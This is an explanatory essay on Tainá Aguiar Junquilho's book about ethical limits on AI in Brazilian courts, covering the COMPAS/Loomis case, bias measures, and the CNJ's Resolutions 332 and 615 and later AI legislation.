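# Tainá Aguiar Junquilho's "Inteligência Artificial no Direito: Limites Éticos"

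## What is the book, and why does it treat ethical AI as a fundamental right?

Tainá Aguiar Junquilho's *Inteligência Artificial no Direito: Limites Éticos* (2022) is a Portuguese-language book about the ethical limits that should apply to artificial intelligence when lawyers and, above all, courts use it. The law publisher JusPodivm published the 208-page book in São Paulo (ISBN 978-85-442-3818-9). Junquilho, a Brazilian legal scholar, developed it from her doctoral thesis at the University of Brasília, *Aplicação de Inteligência Artificial ao Direito* (2022). Cláudia Rosane Roesler supervised the thesis, with Ana Cláudia Farranha as co-supervisor. In 2024, Junquilho was a professor at IDP, a Brazilian teaching and research institute. LIA IDP's *Chamada Pública para Seleção de Novos Pesquisadores(as)* (2024), a call for researchers, lists her and Laura Schertel Mendes as academic coordinators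 of the institute's laboratory on AI governance and regulation.

Junquilho asks which ethical parameters people can identify and take into account when they develop AI for law. She hypothesizes that a minimum set exists. She had searched two Brazilian library catalogues and found work on the ethics of AI in general but little on its limits in law. She structures the book like a machine-learning system, with three "inputs" and an "output". In chapter 1 she defines AI and argues that people may demand its ethical use. The inputs are research articles from 2017 to 2021 (chapter 2), two sets of guidelines for courts, one European and one Brazilian (chapter 3), and eleven interviews (chapter 4). In chapter 5 she compares the three inputs and arrives at six principles: transparency, responsibility, equity, accountability, explainability and sustainability. She considers them necessary but too weak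 without binding rules.

Readers can access the full thesis, but only the front matter and table of contents of the book. Almost all the headings in the two tables of contents match, including those of the interview sections, which Junquilho named after Brazilian songs and poems. The book's one substantial addition is GU.IA-Jus, a guide to applying AI in justice systems, which begins on page 201. The thesis is therefore a good guide to the book's argument, though she may have revised passages under unchanged headings.

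### Slow courts with a great deal of data

Brazil's judges would need more than two years to clear their pending cases even if no new ones arrived, according to a 2021 figure that Junquilho cites from the Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ), or National Council of Justice. The CNJ oversees the administration of the courts and issues rules for them, and it has driven their move away from paper. In 2013 it set up a national electronic case system, and in 2020 it added a shared digital platform and a scheme under which a court handles every step of a case online. The pandemic sped up the move. As a result, anyone who wants to build AI has a very large stock of case files to draw on, although Junquilho points out that court staff have misclassified many of them and left others in a form that software cannot easily use.

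Brazil belongs to the civil-law tradition, in which legislation counts for more than earlier judgments, but the Code of Civil Procedure of 2015 (the 2015 Code) gives precedent more weight. Article 926 requires courts to keep their case law stable and coherent, and article 489 requires them to give proper reasons for each decision. Junquilho sees AI partly as a way of carrying out the Code, since software that finds similar cases helps judges to treat like cases alike. But the duty to give reasons counts against using software that cannot explain its results. Article 20 of the general data protection law (LGPD) gives people a right to review of automated decisions. Junquilho calls this provision imprecise, because the legislature did not say how a review should work or which uses of AI are risky enough to deserve one.

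The courts were already building and using AI by the time she wrote, while these questions were still unsettled. Researchers at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research foundation, had counted 64 AI projects in 47 courts, some running and some still being built. Most came from the courts' own technology teams, and a few from partnerships with federal universities or companies. The software grouped similar cases, classified petitions, suggested draft decisions or answered the public's questions. The count is somewhat generous, because her table of the results includes a federal court's search system that did not yet use AI and a state court's unnamed project that was still at the trial stage. She also had trouble finding news about the projects, and took that as a sign that the judiciary was not being open about them.

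In her acknowledgements, Junquilho thanks "colleagues" from Project Victor, the tool that the University of Brasília and the Supreme Federal Court built to sort appeals, for teaching her a great deal. She had also co-written an article on the project's lessons. She thinks AI can make Brazilian justice faster, cheaper and more consistent, and she repeatedly warns against limits so heavy that they stop development.

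### What counts as AI

Junquilho treats AI as a field of study, like mathematics, and objects to the phrase "an AI". She separates two approaches within it. In the older one, programmers write down the rules a specialist would follow. In the newer one, machine learning, an algorithm finds patterns in data. She focuses on machine learning, mainly artificial neural networks, which she describes as the most widely used technique. She excludes general AI, a system that could do whatever a person can, on the ground that it did not exist. Existing systems, she wrote, solved specific problems.

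That last part is out of date. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a single language model can now draft, summarise, classify and search. But these models are also neural networks, so the difficulty she drew from her definition applies to them.

The difficulty is opacity. Even someone who can see a system's inputs and outputs may be unable to tell how it got from one to the other. Rule-based software mostly avoids this problem, because if a programmer has written "if A, then B", anyone can look up the rule to see why the answer was B. A neural network instead passes its input through many layers of calculation. During training, an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers in those layers to reduce the error in the output. The trained network may perform very well, but nobody wrote down the rule it follows, and the numbers can't be read as reasons. Neural networks, which Junquilho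 chose as her subject, are therefore the kind of AI that is hardest to reconcile with a judge's duty to explain.

### From human choices to a right

In the heading of the central section, Junquilho asks why it is "(direito) fundamental" to demand the ethical application of AI. "Direito" means "right", so the question can be read in two ways: why this demand is a fundamental right, or only why it is essential. Junquilho answers the second question well, but the answer to the first is much thinner.

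Junquilho begins by disputing the neutrality of software, which people tend to trust as impartial because it works with numbers and code. She argues that systems that suggest decisions and predict outcomes are never mere instruments, and that people shape them at every stage. People produce the data and select which of it to use. They write the algorithm, hire the team, choose the organisation that will build the system and decide whether to fund it. They also judge how much risk to accept and whether the results are good enough.

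On that last choice she reproduces four measures that the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade in Rio de Janeiro proposed for AI in the courts: accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score. An invented example shows why they support her. Suppose a tool flags appeals that raise a question the court has already settled. It flags 100, of which 90 are correct, and misses another 60 that it should have flagged. Accuracy is the share of all its classifications, flagged or not, that are right. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 90/100, or 0.90. Recall is the share of the relevant appeals that the tool finds: 90/150, or 0.60. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

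F1 = 2 × (0.90 × 0.60) / (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.72

Somebody at the court has to decide whether it is worse to send ten litigants down the wrong track or to leave sixty repetitive appeals in the queue. That is an ethical decision, and it can't be made from these numbers alone.

For Junquilho, then, the ethics of AI is about human conduct. She takes the point from Dora Kaufman, a Brazilian writer on AI, who holds that AI has no ethics of its own and that the task is to work out good practices for the people who make and use it. In a footnote, Junquilho disagrees with Fabiano Hartmann Peixoto, a law professor whose 2020 book on AI and law she lists among the few Brazilian works close to her subject. Peixoto had written that there was no clear agreement yet on what ethics in AI would mean, and she objects that ethics belongs to human action.

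This may not answer Peixoto's point. He doubted that people agree, and she answers by saying whose conduct is at stake. Engineers and judges can all accept that they must act ethically and still disagree about what that requires. Junquilho's own definitions leave room for that disagreement. She borrows from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman the ideal of a code that is correct for everyone at all times, but mentions only in passing that legal philosophers dispute whether moral judgments are rational at all. Her better reply to Peixoto comes in the later chapters, where she looks empirically for principles that different sources share. Even then, finding the same words in those sources would not necessarily show that they agree on a concept.

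To say what ethical conduct covers, she turns to the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who distinguished three dimensions in a 2019 book on responsible AI:

- Ethics *in* design concerns the development process. The team anticipates what its choices will do to people, involves those with a stake in the result, and checks that the system is socially, legally and ethically acceptable.
- Ethics *by* design concerns the behaviour of the system. Developers decide how it represents moral values, put constraints on what it may do, and build some capacity for ethical reasoning into its algorithms.
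- Ethics *for* design, or for designers, concerns the people and organisations involved. Codes of conduct, regulation, standards and certification hold them to account as they research, build, use and manage AI.

Dignum's scheme suits Junquilho because it spreads responsibility across everyone who handles a system, from the court that commissions it to the staff who use it. Its middle dimension fits less well because it places ethical reasoning inside the machine, and Junquilho has agreed that ethics is a matter for people. When she sums up the scheme, she leaves that element out and mentions only integrity in the use of data and understanding how a model represents things. Her "ethical design" is therefore slightly narrower than Dignum's. In her version, people build limits into a system from its conception and must follow rules themselves.

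Junquilho's argument has a more awkward gap. She concedes that some things, such as the opacity of neural networks, escape human control, yet opacity is among the main dangers she wants ethics to limit. Her best answer would be that a court can decline to use an opaque model or confine it to clerical work, and that people fully control either decision. Her argument needs this point, but she does not spell it out.

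### Does the right follow?

Finally, Junquilho argues that the ethical design of AI must be regarded as a fundamental right. Her reasons are that AI is among the most important technologies of the age and that its risks include threatening democracy and privacy and creating or reinforcing prejudice. She adds that recognising this right would keep AI centred on human beings and help make it trustworthy.

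Her main evidence here is a passage from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says algorithms that alter their users' minds have caused a resurgence of fascism and could end the European Union and NATO. This is a large claim, and it concerns software that selects what people see online. Nothing in the passage bears on a tool that sorts appeals in Brasília. Junquilho offers evidence closer to the courts two chapters later, after she has declared ethical AI a fundamental right.

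Even if the dangers are as grave as Junquilho says, they justify regulation but do not by themselves establish a right. Governments regulate dams and medicines strictly without needing to posit a fundamental right to their ethical design. A right needs a holder who can invoke it, someone who owes a duty, and content definite enough for a judge to enforce. Junquilho assigns the duty to everyone involved in making AI, and leaves the content to principles that she later finds too vague to guide practice.

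She does not derive the right from the Constitution either, and cites no constitutional article in the section where she argues for it. Her wording also shifts. In the abstract, she writes that demanding ethical AI *is* a fundamental right. In the central section, she writes that one must *regard* or *presuppose* ethical design as one, and in the conclusions that ethical design *should have the character* of one. The last version is the most defensible because it is a proposal about how Brazilian law ought to treat AI, which she supports by pointing to the size of the risks and the good that recognizing the right would do. Little else in the thesis depends on the right, since the search for common principles and the call for binding rules would stand without it.

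Junquilho could have based her argument on the Brazilian Constitution. Article 5 leaves its list of rights open to others that follow from the Constitution's principles, and in February 2022 Congress added the protection of personal data to the list. The Constitution also guarantees litigants a full defence and requires courts to give reasons. A litigant who cannot find out why a system classed her appeal as routine cannot properly contest the classification. In chapter 3 Junquilho connects opacity with defence, appeal and the duty to give reasons, so she had most of the premises. Together they would support a right not to have one's case depend on a system that nobody can explain. This right is narrower than the one she announces, and a judge could enforce it without first deciding what ethical design means in general.

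## Which dangers does the book find in legal AI, and where did the existing rules fall short?

Litigants' need for a right against unexplained systems depends on what the software does to their cases. In chapter 3, Junquilho takes five groups of AI uses from the legal literature and matches each to articles of the 2015 Code.

| Use | What the software does | Article of the 2015 Code |
|---|---|---|
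| Prediction | Estimates how a court will rule, or what a claim is worth in a settlement | 63 (choice of court by contract), 926 (coherent case law) |
| Sorting documents | Groups similar cases and classifies petitions | 8 (efficiency) |
| Search | Finds earlier decisions on similar questions | 926 |
| Drafting | Produces summonses, certificates or contracts from speech or older documents | 8 |
| Automated decisions | Supports a judge's decision, or writes orders and judgments | 489 (proper reasons) |

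She sees AI as a way of carrying out the Code, but some of these uses fit that view better than others. Article 63 only lets parties agree on where to sue, and prediction helps them pick the court that suits them. She also pairs automated decisions with the duty they are most likely to breach, though she recognizes the tension. She warns that a court pursuing consistency under article 926 may apply a precedent to a case that differs in some relevant way, and so fail to give the reasons that article 489 requires.

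### Data and jobs

Junquilho lists six dangers: misuse of personal data, bias, opacity, lack of transparency, technological decisionism (applying a standard decision en masse to cases that call for a different one), and the loss of jobs together with the dehumanisation of justice. She links each danger to a legal consequence.

Developers train legal AI on case files, which contain much personal information, some of it sensitive. Junquilho worries about who stores this data. In 2020, São Paulo's state court cancelled a R$1.3 billion contract with Microsoft, which the CNJ had suspended because it held that a US company should not store Brazilian court data. Brazilian servers were not obviously safer, since hackers attacked the Superior Court of Justice that November and Rio Grande do Sul's state court the following April.

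Junquilho's more interesting point about data is that it can give one party an unfair advantage over the other. Some labour courts refused to approve settlements between Uber and its drivers, complaining of "fraud by means of algorithms". In one case the parties had asked for approval less than 24 hours before the judgment was due. A company that can predict which judges will rule against it can settle those cases and fight the others, until the published decisions mostly favour it. A driver with one case can't do this. Opening court data to everyone, as she recommends, would help only drivers who had someone to analyse it for them.

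Of the dangers in the book, the threat to jobs has the weakest connection to law. Junquilho links it to the independence and impartiality of judges, but laying off a clerk doesn't infringe any litigant's rights. She asks whether machine learning compromises judicial independence and leaves the question open. It might if judges got used to signing whatever the software drafted, but that could happen without anyone losing a job.

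### Bias, secrecy and the Loomis case

Junquilho explains bias through the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast, unreflective thinking, which covers only part of the problem. Hasty judgments can enter the data when people label it, but a model can also learn bias from accurate records of an unequal society, as the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst explain in a passage she quotes. If a court or bank then acts on the model's output, its decisions become new data and increase the inequality.

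Her main example of both bias and opacity is COMPAS, an American program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. She recounts how Eric Loomis challenged it after a Wisconsin judge relied on his score to deny him bail, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) shows that he challenged its use in sentencing. Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the COMPAS score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and imposed consecutive sentences totaling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

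Loomis argued that he could not contest his COMPAS risk score because the program's developer, Northpointe, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that he could not see how the program calculated risk, but said he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report and argue from other information that the score was wrong. It upheld the sentence, which the trial judge had said would have been exactly the same without COMPAS.

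They also barred Wisconsin judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a score must carry warnings for the judge, including that the method is secret and that some studies have raised questions about how it treats minorities. The US Supreme Court turned down Loomis's petition in 2017 without giving reasons, though Junquilho says it thought itself too poorly prepared on the technology to hear the case.

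The accurate version supports her argument better because it separates two kinds of opacity that she treats as one. Commercial secrecy kept Loomis from seeing how his scores were calculated. The scores rested largely on criminal history, and nothing in the opinion suggests that Northpointe could not have explained them. A court can avoid that kind of opacity by refusing to use secret software, but publishing a neural network's code would not be enough to explain its results.

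The rule on independent reasons would also suit Brazil. If a judge's written reasons are sound without the software's output, they largely satisfy article 489, regardless of how the model works. But a judge who has already seen the output may write reasons to fit it.

On bias, Junquilho relies on a study of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, by an American investigative newsroom. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also cited the study, as ProPublica reported in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). Junquilho writes that the program gave black defendants higher scores, but the finding was more specific. According to the court, the study used data on 10,000 defendants and found that COMPAS was far more likely to overstate the risk for black defendants than for white ones, and more likely to wrongly class white defendants as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing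 that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

Both sides can be right. In an invented example, two groups have 100 defendants each, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B go on to reoffend. A tool labels 80% of the reoffenders in each group "high risk", and 80% of the "high risk" labels in each group are correct.

- In group A it labels 50 people, of whom 40 reoffend. It has wrongly labelled 10 of the 50 who do not, or 20%.
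- In group B it labels 20 people, of whom 16 reoffend. It has wrongly labelled 4 of the 80 who do not, or 5%.

The label is equally reliable in both groups, but people in group A who will never reoffend are four times as likely to receive it as such people in the other group. Anyone testing the tool for bias has to decide whether to judge it by the label's reliability or by this difference in wrongly applied labels.

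### Twenty appeals in the wrong pile

Junquilho is right to list lack of transparency separately from opacity. She uses "transparency" to mean whether a court tells the public what it has built and where it uses it. A court could hide a very simple program, or publish everything it knows about a neural network and still be unable to explain a particular result.

Both problems matter most when a court sorts cases in bulk. Junquilho also fears "technological decisionism" in this setting, a phrase she takes from the legal scholars Nunes and Marques. Victor is a good test case. It matches appeals to the 27 most frequent themes of "general repercussion", which are constitutional questions that the Supreme Federal Court settles once for all similar cases. This lets the court send matching appeals back to the courts they came from.

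In a hypothetical set of 1,000 appeals, 100 belong to one theme. The system flags 110, 90 of them correctly. It misses 10 that belong, wrongly flags 20 that do not, and correctly leaves 880 unflagged.

Accuracy = (90 + 880) / 1,000 = 97%

Precision = 90 / 110 ≈ 82%

Recall = 90 / 100 = 90%

The court could truthfully report 97% accuracy, but a program that flagged nothing would score 90%, since most of the appeals don't belong to the theme. The ten missed appeals wait in the ordinary queue. The error is more serious for the twenty wrongly flagged appeals, because unless a member of staff catches it, a lower court will apply to them the answer to a question they did not raise.

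In a footnote, Junquilho says a right to explanation could mean a right to information about a system's risks or to the reasons for a particular result. She prefers the first as more effective and easier to put into practice. But it would do little to help those twenty wrongly flagged parties. The court would tell all 110 flagged parties that nearly one flag in five is wrong, and none of the twenty would learn that her own flag was wrong.

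A party in that position needs to know that software grouped her appeal, which theme it chose, and whether a person checked the match. She can then argue that her case raises a different question, even if she doesn't understand neural networks. Article 1,037 of the 2015 Code already allows this kind of argument when a court suspends a case to await a ruling on repetitive appeals. The model's reasons would be more useful to the court, since each party sees only her own case. If all twenty errors came from one stock phrase that lawyers paste into their petitions, court staff could find and correct the cause.

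### The European Charter and Resolution 332

Junquilho then compares two sets of rules written for AI in the courts. One is the European Charter, adopted in December 2018 by CEPEJ, a commission of the Council of Europe. She credits it to the European Union in her citations, but the Council is a separate and larger organisation concerned with human rights. The error matters a little because the Charter is only guidance, while the EU can pass binding legislation, such as the AI regulation whose draft she also discusses. According to CEPEJ (2018), the Charter is aimed at private companies as well as public bodies.

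The Brazilian rules are the CNJ's *Resolução nº 332, de 21 de agosto de 2020* (2020), or Resolution 332, which cites the Charter in its preamble. They were in force when Junquilho wrote the book, but the CNJ has since replaced them with its *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025).

| Matter | European Charter | Resolution 332 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Respect for the European conventions on human rights and data protection, from design to use | Respect for rights in the Constitution and in treaties (art. 4) |
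| Discrimination | Developers and users must not reproduce or aggravate it | Courts must check each model before use, correct any bias, and drop the model if they cannot (art. 7) |
| Quality and security | Certified source documents, intact throughout; mixed teams of judges and researchers | Secure, preferably governmental data; a stored copy for each version of the model; diverse teams (arts. 13–16, 20) |
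| Transparency | Understandable methods, outside audits, renewable certification | Stated aims, documented risks, audit mechanisms and a "satisfactory" explanation (art. 8) |
| User control | Judges may depart from the result; users learn whether it binds them and that they may seek legal advice and go to court | Judges and staff may review a proposal and its data; litigants learn that a system is in use and that its proposals do not bind (arts. 17–18) |
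| Criminal law | An annex puts the profiling of individuals among the uses needing the "most extreme reservations" | Courts should not encourage AI, with exceptions (art. 23) |

The Brazilian text is more demanding on discrimination, since it provides for a court to abandon a model, but it gives litigants less control. Junquilho writes that models should allow constant supervision by citizens and judges, though in article 19 the CNJ assigned supervision only to judges. Litigants and their lawyers are "external users", and the chapter on user control gives them only information.

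The Resolution does not cover Victor, which runs at the Supreme Court. The preamble bases the rules on the CNJ's constitutional authority over the judiciary, "with the exception of the Supreme Federal Court". Junquilho's commentary omits this exception, though it exempts the country's best-known court AI project from the rules she is assessing. The CNJ almost certainly knew about Victor, since the project's academic coordinator, Fabiano Hartmann Peixoto, also sat on the council's working group on AI ethics, according to the author's note in his *Direito e Inteligência Artificial* (2020). Because the limit comes from the Constitution, the Supreme Court would have to adopt its own binding rules.

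### What the Resolution leaves undecided

Junquilho complains that both texts offer principles but few practical rules. CEPEJ seems to have also seen a need for practical guidance, because in 2023, five years after the Charter, it adopted an *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter*. Some of her specific objections to the Resolution are stronger than others.

Junquilho's best objection concerns bias. Article 7 requires courts to approve a model before they use it, but the CNJ did not say how they should test it, and she asks what happens to models built before 2020. Her objection is stronger than she makes it, because when groups differ in their underlying rates, an imperfect tool that treats them equally on some measures will treat them unequally on others. Yet article 7 tells courts to discontinue a model if they cannot eliminate bias "of any nature".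 A literal reading would rule out a great many useful tools, while a loose one would let a court choose whichever measure its tool passes.

She also asks what a "satisfactory" explanation would be, which the Resolution does not define. She could have made more of article 19, however. It says that when a court chooses a technique for a tool that helps draft decisions, the leading criterion must be the explanation of the steps that led to the result. Courts that took this seriously would often have to choose simpler models over neural networks, even if these performed somewhat worse.

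Junquilho asks whether the CNJ's wording that AI in criminal cases is "not encouraged" means that courts may use it if they do so quietly. The wide exceptions cover calculating sentences and limitation periods, sorting files and verifying *reincidência* (repeat offending). She thinks criminal cases need stricter and more precise limits, because punishment takes away people's liberty and should be the law's last resort. She also objects that the CNJ preferred open-source code but did not require it, which leaves room for another COMPAS. In this chapter she raises the possibility of banning some uses but does not commit to a ban.

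She is not careful enough with the word *reincidência*. In Brazilian criminal law it is the status of someone who commits a new crime after a final conviction, so a program that verifies it may only be looking up a record, not predicting a crime. If the CNJ also meant prediction, its safeguard is hard to enforce. The safeguard forbids a model from pointing to a conclusion worse for the defendant than the one the judge would have reached unaided, and nobody can check this unless the judge records a view before seeing the output.

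Article 26 provides for punishing those responsible for breaches, but Junquilho objects that it names neither a procedure nor a type of liability. This may matter less for judges than she suggests, since the CNJ can already discipline them. The gap is more serious for the companies and universities that build some of the systems.

Her last objection is that no rules govern appeals against decisions made with the help of AI. She asks whether the right to review in article 20 of the LGPD might make all such decisions open to challenge. It probably does not, because the article covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, a condition missing from the passage she quotes, and under Resolution 332 a human authority always examines the system's proposal. This puts a litigant in a weak position if the examination was a formality, as it could be for any of the twenty misplaced appeals.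 But the CNJ could not have created a new appeal for such litigants, because the Constitution reserves procedural law to federal legislation. Congress would have to create it.

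## How was the book received, and what became of its proposals?

Reviews of Junquilho's book are hard to find, so it is unclear how scholars outside her circle received it. Its clearest documented use is in a paper from her own laboratory, *Mapeando riscos da IA no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (Caballero, Meier and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote with four others. The paper cites the book twice, once on Project Victor and once for the view that a general AI law should leave the details to the authority in charge of each sector. Neither citation takes up her six principles, her interviews or GU.IA-Jus.

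### From critic to co-drafter

Junquilho's own part in later rule-making is better documented. In November 2023 the CNJ set up a working group to study generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and revise Resolution 332. The order that created the group, *Portaria Presidência n. 338, de 30 de novembro de 2023* (2023), lists Laura Schertel Mendes as an original member and Junquilho among those who joined on 31 January 2024. The group had 30 members, including judges, prosecutors, lawyers and professors. Junquilho had written a 2023 article with two of them, Juliano Maranhão and Fernando Tasso, on transparency about AI in the courts.

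The CNJ (2024) published the group's draft and held a public hearing in September 2024. Its members approved the final text, Resolution 615, in February 2025. The resolution took effect in July 2025 and repealed Resolution 332.

Junquilho therefore helped to revise the rules she had criticised, but this doesn't show that the CNJ took anything from her book. All six of her principles have some counterpart in Resolution 615, although it mentions sustainability only in passing, and one of those mentions is about finances. The overlap is weak evidence of influence. She had picked those principles because many sources already shared them, so they would probably appear in new rules even if nobody at the CNJ had read her book.

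### What Resolution 615 changed

The CNJ now classifies courts' uses of AI as banned, high-risk or low-risk. For high-risk uses, a court must assess the effect on fundamental rights, publish its conclusions and audit the tool regularly. Low-risk uses carry lighter duties. The court that builds or buys a tool classifies it, but a new national committee can overrule that classification.

| Junquilho's objection to Resolution 332 | What the CNJ did in Resolution 615 |
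|---|---|
| No method for testing bias, and no rule for older models | Continuous validation and periodic reports (art. 8); twelve months to bring existing models into line (art. 45) |
| No definition of a "satisfactory" explanation | "Clear understanding" of how the AI decides, "whenever technically possible" (art. 4) |
| AI in criminal cases merely "not encouraged" | A ban on some predictions of crime (art. 10); deciding whether facts amount to a crime is high risk (annex) |
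| A preference for open-source code, but no requirement | Courts may use open-source or commercial tools (art. 38) |
| Punishment without a procedure or a type of liability | Monitoring "without disciplinary character" (art. 40) |
| No rules on appeals | "Contestability" as a principle (art. 3), with no procedure for litigants |

The change on bias is an improvement. The CNJ now targets "abusive or illegal" discrimination instead of bias "of any nature", so a court need not abandon a tool over every statistical difference between groups. Somebody still has to decide which differences are abusive and how to measure them. The CNJ left audit methods to the national committee, whose members it appointed only after the rules had taken effect, in its *Portaria Presidência nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025). Only the CNJ and the judiciary can vote on that committee, though the bar, prosecutors,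 public defenders and civil society may speak.

The CNJ arguably weakened its rules on explanation. It dropped the rule in article 19 of Resolution 332 that made explanation the priority when choosing the technique used in drafting tools. Courts must now make results explainable "whenever technically possible". This often isn't possible with a large neural network, so the duty is weakest for the models that worried Junquilho most. Article 17 partly remedies this by providing for correcting a tool that turns out to be hard to explain, and possibly for discontinuing it if correction fails.

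The enforcement rules fit her argument worst. She had found the penalties in Resolution 332 too vague, and the CNJ then gave the committee no disciplinary role. The committee can only set a deadline for fixing a problem or refer it to another body. One argument for this is that courts must report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and staff are more likely to report their own mistakes if they don't expect to be punished. But Junquilho's main claim was that principles are too weak without binding rules, and a rule with no clear consequence for breaking it is only somewhat stronger than a principle. Companies face firmer terms, because courts' technology contracts must allow termination if the supplier disobeys Brazilian law or court rulings.

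### Two late changes to the draft

Caballero and colleagues applied the September 2024 draft to the 140 AI projects on the CNJ's register. They put 91 in the low-risk class and 26 in the high-risk class, and judged that two would be banned. Another 13 had both low-risk and high-risk functions, and the remaining eight were described in too little detail to classify. The figures are rough because the researchers worked only from what courts had entered in the register and settled doubtful cases by consensus.

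One of the 26 was Intelligentia, a tool at the TRF2, a federal appeals court. Much like Victor, it suggests which theme of repetitive litigation applies to a case. It does this by comparing the case with others that already have a theme, partly by looking for similar wording. The researchers classed tools for sorting cases as low risk, but they rated Intelligentia high risk because they read it as drawing a conclusion about how a precedent applies to particular facts.

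After the hearing, the CNJ added the detection of relevant precedents to the low-risk list, provided that the software does not replace human evaluation. A court could now plausibly classify a tool like Intelligentia as low-risk and skip the impact assessment. This matters for anyone whose appeal is sorted wrongly, since an assessment is one of the few times a court would look for such errors.

The other change was to the draft's ban on tools that assess people's traits or behaviour to judge how likely they are to reoffend. In the final version, the CNJ tied this ban to the reasons judges give for their decisions. The Wisconsin judge who cited Eric Loomis's COMPAS score would still have broken the rule, but a judge who is swayed by a score and then cites other reasons might not.

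The narrower wording has some merit, though. One of the two projects that the researchers considered banned was a tool at Ceará's state court for predicting whether a victim of domestic violence would be attacked again. A court might use such a prediction to decide which women to contact first, and a complete ban would prevent that. Explicitly permitting protective uses would have been better than making the ban depend on what a judge writes down.

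The CNJ also banned the use of personal profiles to justify decisions in labour cases. The ban doesn't help a driver whose opponent can predict how each labour judge will rule, because the CNJ regulates courts, not the companies that appear before them.

### Judges with chatbots

Junquilho knew of GPT-3, an early text-generating model, but the court tools she studied mostly sorted, searched or classified. As late as August 2024, only three of the 140 registered projects used generative AI, although Caballero and colleagues noted that some judges were already using such tools on their own. The CNJ rejected a petitioner's requests concerning the courts' use of ChatGPT and pointed to the working group's studies.

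Text generators make it harder for judges to check a machine's work. Intelligentia proposes a theme, and a clerk can read the appeal to see whether the theme fits. A language model can produce ten pages of argument with a mistake anywhere in them, including a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

Language models also change the problem of opacity, because they will generate reasons for almost any result, and those reasons need not describe how the model reached it. If a judge signs a model's draft after a quick look, the decision may appear to satisfy the duty to give reasons even though nobody has reasoned about the case. Requiring judges to give independent reasons works tolerably well when the software produces only a risk score, but it gives much less protection when software can write the reasons too.

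Her idea of ethical design is also harder to apply. A court or university can build limits into a tool it makes itself, but Resolution 615 lets judges subscribe privately to a commercial system if their court offers no suitable one, and the court has no say in the design of that system's model. The resolution does place sensible limits on use. Judges must undergo training, inform the court, remain fully responsible for their decisions and keep confidential files out of the system unless they are anonymised or otherwise protected.

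Judges may not use outside systems of this kind for high-risk purposes, but low-risk and high-risk uses are hard to tell apart here. Drafting text to support a judicial act is low risk if the judge gives the instructions and decides on the final version, while concluding how the law applies to particular facts is high risk. Suppose one judge tells a chatbot to explain why a claim is out of time, and another pastes in the case file and asks who should win. Both might receive the same draft, and a reviewer could tell only from the prompts that the second judge had broken the rules. Yet the CNJ requires systems under contract to the courts to offer privacy protections, including deleting prompts or not storing them.

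Caballero and colleagues had seen part of this difficulty and recommended moving drafting tools, probably the most consequential use of AI in the courts, into the high-risk class. The recommendation came from Junquilho's own laboratory, but the CNJ kept the tools in the low-risk class and added only that they must work from the judge's instructions.

Courts must tell the public that they use AI, but each judge chooses whether to mention it in a decision, so a litigant may never find out that a chatbot helped to write the judgment. The court's internal system must log the use automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The CNJ seems to have feared that disclosure would invite challenges, since article 1 says transparency should not harm the "efficiency or credibility" of proceedings and decisions. That fear is reasonable, because losing parties would have an incentive to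 blame the software. But they also have the most reason to look for the software's mistakes, which is hard to do if they don't know it was used.

### The bill in Congress

Only Congress could give that litigant a new right of appeal, and a statute could also bind the Supreme Federal Court, which the CNJ cannot regulate. The main candidate is PL 2338/2023, a general AI bill that Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced, based on a report by a commission of jurists. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

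The bill has moved slowly since. A special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, summarised by Data Privacy Brasil (2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still working on the text and needed to talk to the Senate before a vote (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By July the vote had been postponed until after that year's elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). On 1 October 2026 the Chamber was still discussing the bill along with 37 attached proposals (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*).

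Junquilho's laboratory cited her book for the idea of a general AI law with details for each sector. Brazil instead adopted detailed rules for courts first and, as of October 2026, has no general AI law.

The bill might add less for litigants than its scope suggests. Caballero and colleagues quote the clause on courts as it stood in September 2024, before the Senate vote. That version classed systems that help judges investigate facts or apply the law as high risk only where there was a risk to individual liberties and the democratic rule of law. A driver's claim for unpaid wages would probably not meet that condition. The CNJ's existing rules for courts are broader on this point than that version of the bill, because their high-risk class covers conclusions about how the law applies to any case, criminal or not.

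### Junquilho's later positions

In 2024 Junquilho and Mendes published a chapter on AI and democracy in Rosa and Araujo's *Direito e novas tecnologias*. They discuss deepfakes, false content during elections and crises, and the difficulty of moderating what chatbots produce. Their examples include fake nude images of pupils at a school in Rio de Janeiro, and AI-made campaign images from Argentina's 2023 presidential election that had drawn more than 30 million views. They call for tools to detect and label such material, crisis procedures on the large platforms, and a law similar to PL 2338.

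Little of this concerns courts, but it is better evidence for the book's claim that AI threatens democracy than Stuart Russell's remark about NATO. It is still incomplete, since a view count doesn't show that the images changed anyone's vote.

Junquilho again mentioned the fundamental right in undated slides she prepared for the Senate in 2025 or later. One slide included the phrase "responsible AI as a fundamental right" next to "ethical design", without giving an argument. Her main subject was PL 4/2025, a bill to reform the Civil Code, and she urged senators to bring its AI provisions into line with PL 2338.

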